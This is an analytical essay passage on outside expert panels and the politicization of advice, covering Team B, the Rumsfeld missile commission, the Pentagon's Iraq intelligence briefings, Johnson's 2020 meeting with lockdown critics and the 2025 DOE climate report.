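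Later testimony partly supports this argument. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials in a study for the Pentagon, published in 1995 as *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*. They found that the Soviet General Staff had prepared seriously for nuclear war and for striking first if it thought an American attack was coming. An analyst who assumed that Soviet generals thought like American arms control experts would have missed this.

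The same interviews also count against the panel's broader conclusion that Soviet leaders might use a nuclear advantage to challenge the West directly. One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which the staff told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million of his people. When they asked him to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, he was visibly shaken and kept asking whether it was only an exercise. Hines and colleagues concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. Garthoff likewise finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war.

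The panel inferred political intentions from military plans, but generals in any country may plan to win a war that their government is desperate to avoid.

Pipes also treated the Soviet build-up itself as evidence of intent. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union had caught up and kept adding them. Garthoff replies that the Americans had found a more effective way to expand, by putting several warheads on each missile. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 long-range warheads and bombs, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000.

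The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a 2025 reprint of extracts, credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and maintains that some of the faults the panel identified persist. The editors cut the sentence about how the organizers selected the members, so readers can't tell that the panel was chosen to disagree with the CIA.

### Did the exercise cause the arms build-up?

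In Cahn's account, the panel shaped the "window of vulnerability", the idea that a Soviet surprise attack could soon destroy America's land-based missiles, and the United States then undertook a trillion-dollar military build-up against an exaggerated threat. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the window would not have mattered even if it had existed, because the outcome of such an attack was highly uncertain and America's other nuclear forces would still have been a formidable deterrent.

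The order of events makes it hard to blame the build-up on the panel. The Committee on the Present Danger, a campaign group that issued very similar warnings, formed in March 1976, two months before Bush approved the exercise. Pipes, Nitze and another panel member, William Van Cleave, all had leading roles in the committee. Jimmy Carter, who became president a few weeks after the panel reported, abolished the advisory board and signed another arms control agreement with Moscow in 1979. American policy became more consistently confrontational only after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year and Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. The official warning that American missiles would soon be vulnerable was based on the later Soviet tests.

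The panel may still have helped the campaign. Its members could tell the public they had seen the secret evidence, and the leaks damaged the reputation of earlier estimates. Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981, and William Casey, who had served on the advisory board, became head of the CIA. But they probably owed these posts to political connections and views they had before 1976. Team B's work coincided with the shift towards higher spending and may have made it easier to defend, but the record doesn't show that spending would have been lower without it.

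Congress's General Accounting Office later found that military officials had exaggerated Soviet weapons during the 1980s. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first defence secretary, defended this to reporters: "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business" because "you can't afford to be wrong". His argument leaves out the cost of the precaution. It also confuses a decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to elected leaders, with a judgement about what the Soviet Union was likely to do.

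### The missile estimate of 1995 and its first review

Twenty years later critics made a similar complaint about intelligence estimates of smaller states. The agencies concluded in a November 1995 NIE that no country besides the established nuclear powers would, within 15 years, develop or acquire a ballistic missile that could reach Canada or the 48 contiguous American states. They also noted that a missile North Korea was developing might reach parts of Alaska and Hawaii.

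Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defence in place by 2003. President Clinton vetoed their bill in December 1995, arguing that the intelligence agencies foresaw no long-range missile threat in the coming decade. Some Republicans then accused the agencies of shaping their estimate to help him. Congress ordered two outside reviews, one by a small panel and one by a larger commission.

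Robert Gates, who had warned CIA analysts against politicization as their director in 1992, led the panel. In December 1996 it reported no evidence that anyone had slanted the estimate, but it harshly criticized the work. It found that the analysts had rushed, expressed more certainty than their evidence allowed, and given too little thought to how a country might get a missile sooner, such as through foreign help. The panel also saw no reason to treat Alaska and Hawaii separately, since both are American states.

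Yet Gates and his colleagues thought the main conclusion was right, and that the technical case against an early threat from a home-built missile was even stronger than the analysts had made it. An official who wanted only to know whether to trust the estimate could easily have misread this review. The analysts had defended a sound conclusion poorly, and critics who assumed that poor work must come from political pressure were wrong.

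### From what is likely to what is possible

The commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, reported in July 1998. Republican leaders in Congress had picked six of its nine members and Democratic leaders three. The members included Wolfowitz, who had served on Pipes's panel, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing critic of national missile defence. All nine signed the report.

The commissioners asked what a hostile government could do if it tried hard, instead of what it would probably do. They reasoned that such a government could buy foreign parts and expertise, hide much of its work, and accept a missile far less accurate and reliable than an American one. They therefore concluded that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within about ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know about the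 decision.

Suppose a government has a 50% chance of deciding to build a long-range missile, a 40% chance of keeping up the effort if it does, and a 50% chance of then succeeding within five years. The chance that all three happen is 10%. An analyst who reports what is likely will say that the country probably won't have the missile in five years, while one who reports what is possible will say that it could. Both are right, but a reader who hears only the first will think the danger is much smaller than a reader who hears only the second.

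Reporting what is possible can be useful because a missile defence takes many years to build, and a government that waits until an attack is likely may start too late. An assessment of what is possible also helps officials decide which warning signs to look for. But they can't use it alone to decide how much to spend on a defence, because that depends on how likely the danger is as well as how bad it would be.

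The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, told Congress that they still expected to have enough warning. A week later, on 31 August, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan to try to put a satellite in orbit. It failed, but the rocket had a third stage that American analysts hadn't expected, which seemed to confirm the commission's warning of surprises.

The launch did not immediately change the Senate's vote on missile defence. In May 1998 the Senate had voted 59 to 41 to move ahead with a missile defence bill, one vote short of the 60 needed. On 9 September, after the commission's report and the rocket launch, it voted again with the same result. The deadlock ended after the Clinton administration changed its position. In January 1999 the administration acknowledged a growing threat and budgeted a further $6.6 billion, and in March the Senate passed a revised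 bill by 97 to 3. The law, which Clinton signed in July, committed the country to deploy a defence as soon as technology allowed.

The report and the launch probably both influenced the administration, but they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The agencies' revised estimate can't have caused the law, because the public version of the estimate appeared only in September 1999.

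In that estimate, the agencies projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an intercontinental missile threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran and possibly one from Iraq. New evidence explains part of the change since 1995. But as the arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione pointed out, the agencies had also changed what they were measuring. They now emphasized missiles that a country could build, counted a threat from the first successful flight test instead of from deployment, and included any missile able to reach any part of the 50 states. Each change made the threat appear earlier, even if North Korea and Iran did exactly what analysts had previously expected. Some analysts objected in the estimate itself that emphasizing what countries could do gave too much weight to implausible developments.

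### What North Korea and Iran did

The 1995 estimate's main forecast was correct, as no new country had a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states by the end of 2010. The 1999 estimate had suggested that North Korea might test its larger rocket, the Taepodong-2, that year, but the first test came in 2006 and failed in less than a minute. North Korea put a satellite in orbit in December 2012 and first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after Rumsfeld's commission reported.

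Iran put a satellite in orbit in 2009 but had tested no intercontinental missile by 2015. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still judged that Iran could have a usable one by 2035 if it chose to build it. Iraq never came close to having one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, after an intelligence estimate that overstated the threat from its weapons programs.

These results don't strictly refute the commission. It said what countries could do within five years of a decision, and nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders made theirs. This is a weakness in the forecast, because the lack of a missile by any particular date couldn't prove it wrong. North Korea also suspended long-range flight tests from 1999 to 2006 after talks with the United States, so diplomacy may have delayed the programme. The commission was right that foreign help mattered and that the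 agencies could miss important developments, and North Korea did eventually get the missile.

### The two exercises compared

| | Pipes's panel, 1976 | Rumsfeld's commission, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the members | The director of central intelligence, with help from the board that had complained | Leaders of both parties in Congress |
| Members' views | All more alarmed than the agencies | Mixed, with a Republican majority among the appointments |
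| Access to data | The same as the official analysts | Very broad, including secrets that many analysts couldn't see |
| Question | Whether a good case existed for a greater threat | How serious the missile threat was, which members answered by asking what could happen |
| Official analysts' chance to reply | Exchange of drafts, meetings and written comments | Briefings to the commission, but no reply printed with its report |

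The 1998 commission had the better membership because it included people who usually disagreed. Officials had reason to take a text signed by both Garwin and Wolfowitz more seriously than a report by ten people who already agreed. The 1976 rules gave the official analysts a better chance to reply, although the leaks and the uneven debates wasted much of that chance. Both groups had access to the agencies' classified information, so lack of information doesn't explain the errors in either case.

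The commissioners' unanimity is also less impressive than it looks. People who disagree about how likely an attack is can still agree that it is possible, so a report about possibilities is easier for everyone to sign. Garwin objected publicly when supporters of missile defence used the report to argue for deployment, which the commission had not recommended. If the commission had been required to estimate how likely each threat was, its report might not have been unanimous, but it would have shown Congress where the nine members differed.

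## Iraq's weapons: a parallel channel to policymakers

The intelligence agencies knew about the work of the outsiders in 1976 and 1998. In the summer of 2002, three Pentagon staff members prepared a rival reading of the evidence on Iraq and al-Qaeda. They later presented a version of it to the White House without telling George Tenet, the director of central intelligence.

To make its case for war, the Bush administration argued that Iraq was helping terrorists and developing forbidden weapons. Officials bypassed analysts who disagreed with them about terrorism. Most agencies supported the administration's view on weapons, and the experts who objected recorded their dissent in a classified estimate.

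### Two offices that people confuse

Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, oversaw both offices at the centre of the later controversy. After the September 2001 attacks, he asked two people to study how terrorist groups worked with one another and with governments. Both had left by early 2002, when Feith set up the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group to continue the work. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) lent it two analysts, one of whom left in April.

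The Office of Special Plans, an enlarged Iraq desk that began work in August 2002, planned policy for a possible war and its aftermath. According to Richelson's *Special Plans and Double Meanings* (2014), Feith and a colleague chose the vague name because they expected a fuss if journalists learned of a new Iraq office while the president was stressing diplomacy. The name attracted suspicion anyway, partly because the armed forces had used "special plans" as a euphemism for deception since the Second World War.

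A senator asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the Office of Special Plans, but the inspector general found that the office had done none of the work in question. Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* and the Federation of American Scientists' *IG Report on DoD Intel Office* still credited the work to that office. The evaluation group's last member worked on the briefing with a DIA analyst on loan to another of Feith's offices and an assistant to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense.

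### Three versions of one briefing

In July 2002 Wolfowitz told his assistant to prepare a briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda for Donald Rumsfeld, who was defense secretary again. Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, later defended the work in *Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). It explained that many analysts assumed Iraq's secular government would never cooperate with Islamic extremists, and that Wolfowitz wanted to know how the same reports would look without that assumption. This was a reasonable question, much like Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging.

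The DIA analyst already had a grievance. Earlier that year she had found a 1998 CIA report that Osama bin Laden had requested and received training from an Iraqi service, and she urged military intelligence to circulate the underlying reports. According to a memorandum from the time, a senior analyst replied that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". That reason was as political as anything the critics later found in Feith's office. He also called the information old and "only a tid-bit", which would have been a proper reason to refuse.

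In late July she wrote a memo, "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", urging the agencies to find that Iraq had supported al-Qaeda's terrorism. The three staff members based their briefing on the memo's 26 points and gave it in three versions. Within a week of the first version, another DIA analyst had reviewed the points and disagreed with more than half of them.

| Audience | Date in 2002 | Slide criticizing the agencies' methods | Iraqi coordination with al-Qaeda on the September 2001 attacks |
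|---|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld | 8 August | Included | "One indication" |
| Tenet | 15 August | Left out | "One possible indication" |
| Stephen Hadley, deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff | September | Included | "Some indications of possible" coordination |

The suggestion that Iraq had a role in the attacks was based on a Czech report that the lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. The slides listed this meeting among "known" contacts, although the CIA had described the reporting as contradictory in June 2002. Investigators later concluded that the meeting never happened.

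Tenet called the presentation useful, but later said he was politely ending the meeting. He sent Feith's staff to talk to the agencies' analysts. On 20 August, the analysts accepted some of the staff's suggestions and rejected others. The September version of the presentation did not mention the remaining disagreements. Feith said he had removed the slide criticizing the agencies from Tenet's version because its tone might distract from the substance. As a result, Tenet never saw the criticism, while the White House saw it without the agencies' reply. Tenet learned of the White House briefing about two years later.

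### Lawful but "inappropriate"

The acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, presented his findings in February 2007 at a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). He concluded that Feith's office had distributed "alternative intelligence assessments". This was lawful, and Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorized it. Gimble did not object to alternative analysis as such, but he considered the office's conduct inappropriate because its briefing didn't make clear how far the intelligence agencies disagreed with it.

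Each side quoted the part of this verdict that suited it. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, called the findings a "devastating condemnation". A Pentagon news story, *IG Report* (2007), presented them as the third determination that the work was legal and authorized.

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy replied that Rumsfeld was entitled to ask his own staff for a critique, that every version was marked as a draft, and that the people briefed already had the agencies' reports. It warned that policy staff would be discouraged from asking hard questions if they had to set out the agencies' consensus whenever they disagreed with it. It could also point out that Tenet had told Congress of "solid reporting" of senior contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda going back a decade.

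Some of this is persuasive, since Hadley and Libby probably knew that the CIA was sceptical. But they may not have known that an intelligence analyst had gone through the points behind the briefing and rejected more than half of them, and the briefers could have told them with one more slide. Vice President Dick Cheney also treated the office's work as more than a draft critique. When a later summary by Feith's office leaked to a magazine, Cheney publicly recommended the resulting article as the "best source of information" on the subject.

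In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence unanimously found that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's work on terrorism, and some analysts said the questions had led them to reports they had overlooked. These benefits came from putting the arguments to the analysts in August, not from leaving out their answers in September.

### The aluminium tubes

The dispute over Iraq's nuclear programme began before the September 11 attacks. Early in 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes of very strong aluminium alloy. A centrifuge can make fuel for a nuclear bomb by spinning uranium gas at great speed, which separates the lighter atoms that the bomb needs from the heavier ones. Its rotor, the part that spins, is a strong, thin-walled tube. That April a CIA analyst concluded that the tubes had little use outside centrifuges.

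Specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, disagreed almost at once. They thought the tubes were too narrow and too long to make good rotors, with walls about three times too thick. The tubes matched the ones Iraq had long used to make 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Iraq could in principle have adapted them for centrifuges, but doing so would have been needlessly difficult.

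The CIA's side pointed out that Iraq had tried to hide the purchases and had specified a stronger alloy and more exact dimensions than a cheap rocket seemed to need. The Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but they were mistaken, since an American rocket used the same alloy.

Most of the agencies that agreed with the CIA had no centrifuge specialists of their own, so their support added little independent evidence. By Goldman's tests for judging experts, the Energy Department deserved more weight on this question than it would have received from a count of agencies, which favored the CIA.

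In September 2002, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies produced one in about three weeks. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Most agencies regarded the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy as "compelling evidence" that it was trying to enrich uranium again.

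Two agencies dissented under their own names. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but agreed on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted Energy's technical judgement and also wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. Energy's agreement with the main conclusion weakened the effect of its objection, because a reader who cared only about that conclusion would have found just one agency against it.

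After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets.

### What the public read

Officials cited the tubes publicly before the agencies had finished the estimate. On 8 September 2002 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a television interviewer that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Energy Department had been disputing this for more than a year.

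On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. The agency wrote that most specialists believed the tubes were for centrifuges but that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that "some" included the government's own centrifuge experts. The agency also wrote that "most" analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that word was the only sign of the State Department's broader dissent. The paper omitted an Air Force dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones.

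Intelligence officials also cut many phrases from the paper, such as "we judge", that had marked conclusions as estimates. The Senate committee later found that these cuts misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. Pillar, then the senior analyst for the Middle East, has said he regrets helping to write the paper because its purpose was to strengthen the public case for war.

Congress voted to authorize force a week later. Its members could read the classified estimate, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. The summary included the State Department's dissent, so legislators could see the disagreement that the agencies had hidden from voters.

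Something similar happened in Britain. The government's dossier of September 2002 admitted that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, but it left out the British analysts' view that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering to work as rotors. The Butler review, an official inquiry, found that this omission made the nuclear explanation look stronger than it was.

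### What each inquiry could examine

| Inquiry | Its question | What it found about pressure | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence committee, July 2004 | How good was the intelligence before the war? | No evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgements on weapons | How officials used the intelligence, which it postponed |
| Butler review, July 2004 | How accurate was British intelligence on weapons, and did the government use it faithfully? | No deliberate distortion | Whether going to war was the right political decision |
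| Silberman-Robb commission, March 2005 | Why were the American agencies wrong about Iraq's weapons? | No analyst reported changing a judgement because of political pressure | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Pentagon inspector general, February 2007 | Did Feith's office do unlawful, unauthorized or inappropriate intelligence work? | Feith's staff denied that anyone had pressured them | Weapons, and the motives for leaving out the dissent |
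| Senate intelligence committee, June 2008 | Did officials' public statements match the intelligence? | Not part of its question | Whether the agencies' judgements were sound, which it had covered in 2004 |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent much of its oversight effort in 2003 and 2004 on Iraq's weapons, according to its *Committee Activities* (2006). The committee's first report blamed the intelligence agencies for overstating what they knew, and every member could support it. Members later divided over the administration's conduct, and the committee adopted its 2008 findings on that subject by ten votes to five.

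The majority concluded that the intelligence generally supported officials' statements about a nuclear programme, but that those statements did not convey how seriously the agencies disagreed. It found no such support for statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. On the same day, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence issued its *Report on Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008). The report's full title names both of Feith's offices, but it dealt mainly with secret meetings between Pentagon officials and Iranians.

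The Silberman-Robb commission, which President Bush appointed, called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no political pressure but acknowledged that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. The commissioners had no authority to examine how officials used the estimates, so people are wrong to cite them as having cleared the administration of misusing intelligence.

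### Do the analysts' denials settle it?

Evidence beyond the analysts' own word also counts against politicization. The CIA reached its view of the tubes five months before the 2001 attacks, when the administration had no public case for war to defend. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the invasion, also suspected that Iraq had forbidden weapons. And the agencies largely resisted the administration on al-Qaeda, where officials pushed hardest, which makes pressure a less likely explanation for their errors about weapons.

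Pillar replies that asking analysts whether anyone directly pressured them would expose only the crudest interference. He looks instead at what officials asked for. They repeatedly requested evidence of Iraqi links to al-Qaeda, but he recalls that no policymaker asked him for a broad assessment of Iraq until a year after the invasion. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization told the Senate committee that the "hammering" of analysts over Iraq was the hardest he had seen in 32 years.

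Rovner relies more on timing. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained far fewer doubts than earlier ones, and he argues that new evidence was too thin to explain the change. By then the administration had committed itself publicly and needed votes in Congress. But analysts had another reason to become bolder. They had failed to prevent the 2001 attacks and had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of missing another threat would have pushed the estimate in the same direction at about the same time, so we can't tell from its timing which influence mattered more.

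The analysts' denials are stronger evidence against direct orders than against subtle influence, which analysts may not notice in themselves. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that officials ordered an analyst to change a conclusion. An analyst who received such an order might deny it 30% of the time, and one who didn't would deny it 95% of the time. A denial then lowers the probability to 24%. If investigators instead suspect subtle influence, perhaps 80% of affected analysts would also deny it, so a denial would lower the probability only from 50% to 46%.

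Documents are more reliable than testimony for showing how the intelligence was presented, because comparing them doesn't depend on a witness's memory or honesty. Anyone can compare the three versions of the Pentagon briefing, or the classified estimate with the public paper, and see what is missing. These comparisons don't reveal motives, though. Gimble's staff had the slides but no record of what the briefers said aloud. They did not interview Hadley, Libby or Rice, and did not put Feith under oath.

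No inquiry could establish what the analysts would have written under a president who did not want a war. They might well have made the same mistake about the tubes, since the CIA had already made it in April 2001. The public would still have been better informed if the October paper had named the Energy Department.

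## Hand-picked scientists: the pandemic in 2020 and climate in 2025

Much of the evidence in the disputes over Soviet missiles and Iraq's weapons was secret, but the evidence on Covid-19 and climate change is mostly public. So many scientists study it that an official can usually find a qualified one who supports a given policy. In September 2020 Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, invited critics of lockdown to a meeting with his official advisers. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five critics of mainstream climate assessments to write a report by themselves.

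### Why a prime minister might look elsewhere

Britain's main source of scientific advice during the pandemic was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired it together. More than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, later led the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which examined how ministers used this advice. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) praised the quality of the advice but found faults in how SAGE recruited scientists and reported their disagreements.

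Vallance acknowledged that the organizers tended to appoint experts they already knew. One modeller told the Inquiry that colleagues from two London institutions dominated the modelling group, which he thought made its advice less robust. SAGE's minutes recorded a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, argued that this steered ministers towards a narrow set of options.

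Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice. He thought a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask the chief advisers which one to believe, and so rely on one person's judgement instead of a group's. Vallance and Whitty also described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person. Hallett largely sided with Van-Tam, but recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain. American intelligence estimates go further by printing named dissents.

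### The advice and the meeting of 20 September

By the end of the summer, infections were rising again. Epidemiologists track an epidemic with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is above 1, the epidemic grows. The table draws on Vallance's witness statement, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), and the *SAGE 56 minutes* (2020), *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) and *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020).

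| Date of SAGE meeting in 2020 | Advice | Government action in England |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | The situation resembled early February; R was 1.0–1.2 | From 14 September, a limit of six people at most gatherings |
| 17 September | R was 1.1–1.4; without action, hospital admissions could overwhelm the health service | On 20 September, Johnson's meeting with outside scientists |
| 21 September | New infections might be doubling every seven days; only a package of measures would reverse this | From 24 September, pubs and restaurants closed at 10 p.m., and people worked from home if they could |
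| 24 September | R was 1.2–1.5; further measures would work better the sooner they began | From 14 October, restrictions that varied by region |

SAGE's stronger option was a "circuit breaker", a short period of strict closures to interrupt the spread of the virus. Vallance was confident he had told Johnson that the limit of six people would not be enough to bring R below 1.

Johnson held the meeting, titled "Should government intervene now and if so, how?", by video on a Sunday evening. It lasted long enough for him to question each guest. According to the *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (Johnson, 2023), John Edmunds and Angela McLean represented the conventional view among epidemiologists, while Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both Oxford professors, opposed it. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, described his country's looser approach. Vallance, Whitty and Rishi Sunak,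 then the finance minister, also attended.

Edmunds argued for a fast, large response and gave figures showing that delaying a circuit breaker would lead to far more cases. In her briefing note, included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023), Gupta proposed protecting vulnerable people while those at low risk built up immunity. Tegnell answered yes to the question in his note's title. He called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing, and listed measures aimed at restaurants, large gatherings and care homes.

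Johnson and Gupta came away with opposite impressions. Johnson recalled that the "so-called dissenters" seemed to agree with SAGE when he pressed them, and that the exercise gave him more confidence in the official advice. Gupta recalled in *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2023) that everyone invited except Edmunds broadly supported Tegnell. Both could claim Tegnell as an ally because he favoured government action but preferred targeted, partly voluntary measures.

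Gupta also complained that Johnson questioned the scientists one by one, with no panel discussion. Johnson heard both sides but didn't hear either properly test the other's claims. The next day Gupta emailed officials to say she had been unable to answer Edmunds and McLean, and added further points. Officials circulated responses among themselves, but Johnson doesn't think he saw the exchange at the time.

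### What followed the decision

Johnson did not order a circuit breaker. Hallett found that he repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions through September and October, and England entered a four-week lockdown on 5 November. When infections are doubling every seven days, they quadruple during a two-week delay. Hallett concluded in *Module 2 Report* that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

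That conclusion is plausible, but short closures did not prevent a winter wave in Wales or Northern Ireland. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Northern Ireland began a four-week circuit breaker on 16 October, although its advisers had asked for six weeks, and Wales began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Hallett blames the failures on delay in Wales and on restrictions that ended too soon in both places. A more transmissible variant was also spreading from Kent by then, so even a well-timed circuit breaker might only have postponed another lockdown.

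It is also unclear whether the dissenters influenced Johnson. He says they did not persuade him and that he wanted to give the limit of six people a chance to work. He wrote this three years later for an inquiry into his own conduct, so he had reason to play down their influence. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his staff until 1 November. But Johnson had other reasons to avoid a lockdown, including its cost, and might have made the same decision without the meeting.

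Hallett did not object to his consulting critics. *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), a local blogger's post, reproduces her finding that ministers may reject scientific advice if they clearly understand their reasons and the implications. That is a fairer standard than whether they followed the science, because SAGE could estimate a lockdown's effect on infections but had no authority to decide how much freedom or schooling was worth giving up.

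### The Great Barrington Declaration

The week after the meeting, Gupta, Heneghan and a colleague published an open letter, which led academics in the United States to contact Gupta. On 4 October she, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard issued the Great Barrington Declaration, named after the Massachusetts town where they met. They called for "focused protection", which would shield the people most likely to die while others resumed normal life and acquired immunity through infection. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, hosted them. Gupta denies that the institute paid them or that they shared its politics.

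Two days later the three met Alex Azar, the US health secretary, and Scott Atlas, President Trump's pandemic adviser, in Washington. Atlas already shared many of their views. Azar wrote publicly that he had heard strong reinforcement of the administration's existing strategy. He did not have the three debate scientists who disagreed with them there. This was closer to selective amplification than Johnson's meeting was, although a private meeting with a cabinet member is not improper in itself.

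The dispute was partly about how close the population was to herd immunity. In the simplest model, if each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the epidemic starts to shrink when more than two-thirds of people are immune, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. Gupta argued that the threshold could be lower, since people differ in susceptibility and some may have had partial protection from earlier coronaviruses. She admitted in her note to Johnson that nobody could measure how close Britain was to the threshold.

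A national survey that summer had found antibodies in only about 6% of adults in England. Gupta replies that antibodies fade within months, so surveys missed many earlier infections. She also argues that infections should have surged when the first lockdown ended if it had been holding them down. But the government lifted restrictions gradually, during the summer, and infections were rising quickly by September. Gupta attributes the second wave to fading immunity, though more contact between people would also explain it. More than 80,000 people in Britain died in that wave despite two further lockdowns, so the protection acquired in the spring was far from enough.

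Dissent had been more useful in the spring. In March, Gupta and colleagues showed that the death figures then available were consistent with two explanations. The virus might have spread widely and killed a small share of those infected, or spread less and killed a larger share. They called for antibody surveys to find out which was true. Vallance acknowledged the uncertainty, and Neil Ferguson, a leading modeller who thought the virus had not spread far, agreed that surveys were needed.

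### Did official advice neglect the harms of lockdown?

Gupta thinks governments got the precautionary principle backwards, because lockdowns were certain to hurt people, especially the poor and the young, while their effect on the epidemic was uncertain. Hallett rejects the claim that the first lockdown was a mistake, but agrees with part of Gupta's criticism. She found that none of the UK's four governments had looked seriously enough at the wider harms of lockdown, including the effects of closing schools on children's education and health.

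SAGE was only partly responsible. Its remit covered science, and Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that advising on economic effects was not SAGE's job. It did consider some harms. That month it judged that the virus posed little risk to children's health but closing schools did children significant harm, and it strongly favoured reopening schools. Its minutes for 21 September begin with the "effectiveness and harms" of the available measures.

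Ministers also heard economic arguments from other people. Vallance remembers officials making them forcefully when the government relaxed the rule that people stay two metres apart. In August the government subsidized restaurant meals without formally asking SAGE for advice. Vallance thought it entirely predictable that this would raise infections. The public could eventually read SAGE's minutes but had no comparable published assessment of what lockdown would cost. So critics were right that an important part of the evidence was missing, even if they were wrong about how near the epidemic was to ending.

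Later in October, opponents of focused protection published the John Snow Memorandum. They estimated that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, too many to isolate from everyone else, and doubted that infection would give lasting immunity. Gupta disputes the claim about immunity but accepts that it was reasonable to ask how focused protection would work in practice. She says critics ridiculed the idea instead of discussing it.

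Officials sometimes treated the dissenters badly. Four days after the declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the head of the US National Institutes of Health, called the scientists who wrote it "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. A rebuttal was legitimate, but Collins led the country's largest funder of medical research, and scientists who depended on its grants might reasonably have hesitated to side with the dissenters. SAGE members also received abuse and threats, partly because ministers kept claiming to "follow the science", which made advisers look responsible for political decisions.

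### Five authors and a climate report

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles once it has made this "endangerment finding". Repealing the finding would remove the legal basis for those limits.

Wright, who had run an oilfield services company before joining the government, recruited John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five, four physical scientists and the economist McKitrick, were known for doubting mainstream climate assessments. They began work in early April 2025 and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists later alleged in a court complaint that the government kept the Climate Working Group's existence secret for months.

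Wright's department published the report on 29 July, the day the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. The EPA cited the report in its proposal before outside scientists could comment on it.

The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate. They argued that the warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that many climate models overestimate it, and that the direct effect of American emission cuts on global temperatures would be too small to detect. They also wrote that US records did not support claims that hurricanes, floods and droughts had become more frequent or more intense.

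The scientists' doubts about climate models were predictable, so by Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, an official should have learned most from their agreement that emissions cause warming.

In early September more than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages. They accused the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting research. Zeke Hausfather, for example, complained that the report left out his 2019 finding that past climate models predicted warming well, and used a chart from the same study's supplementary material to cast doubt on models.

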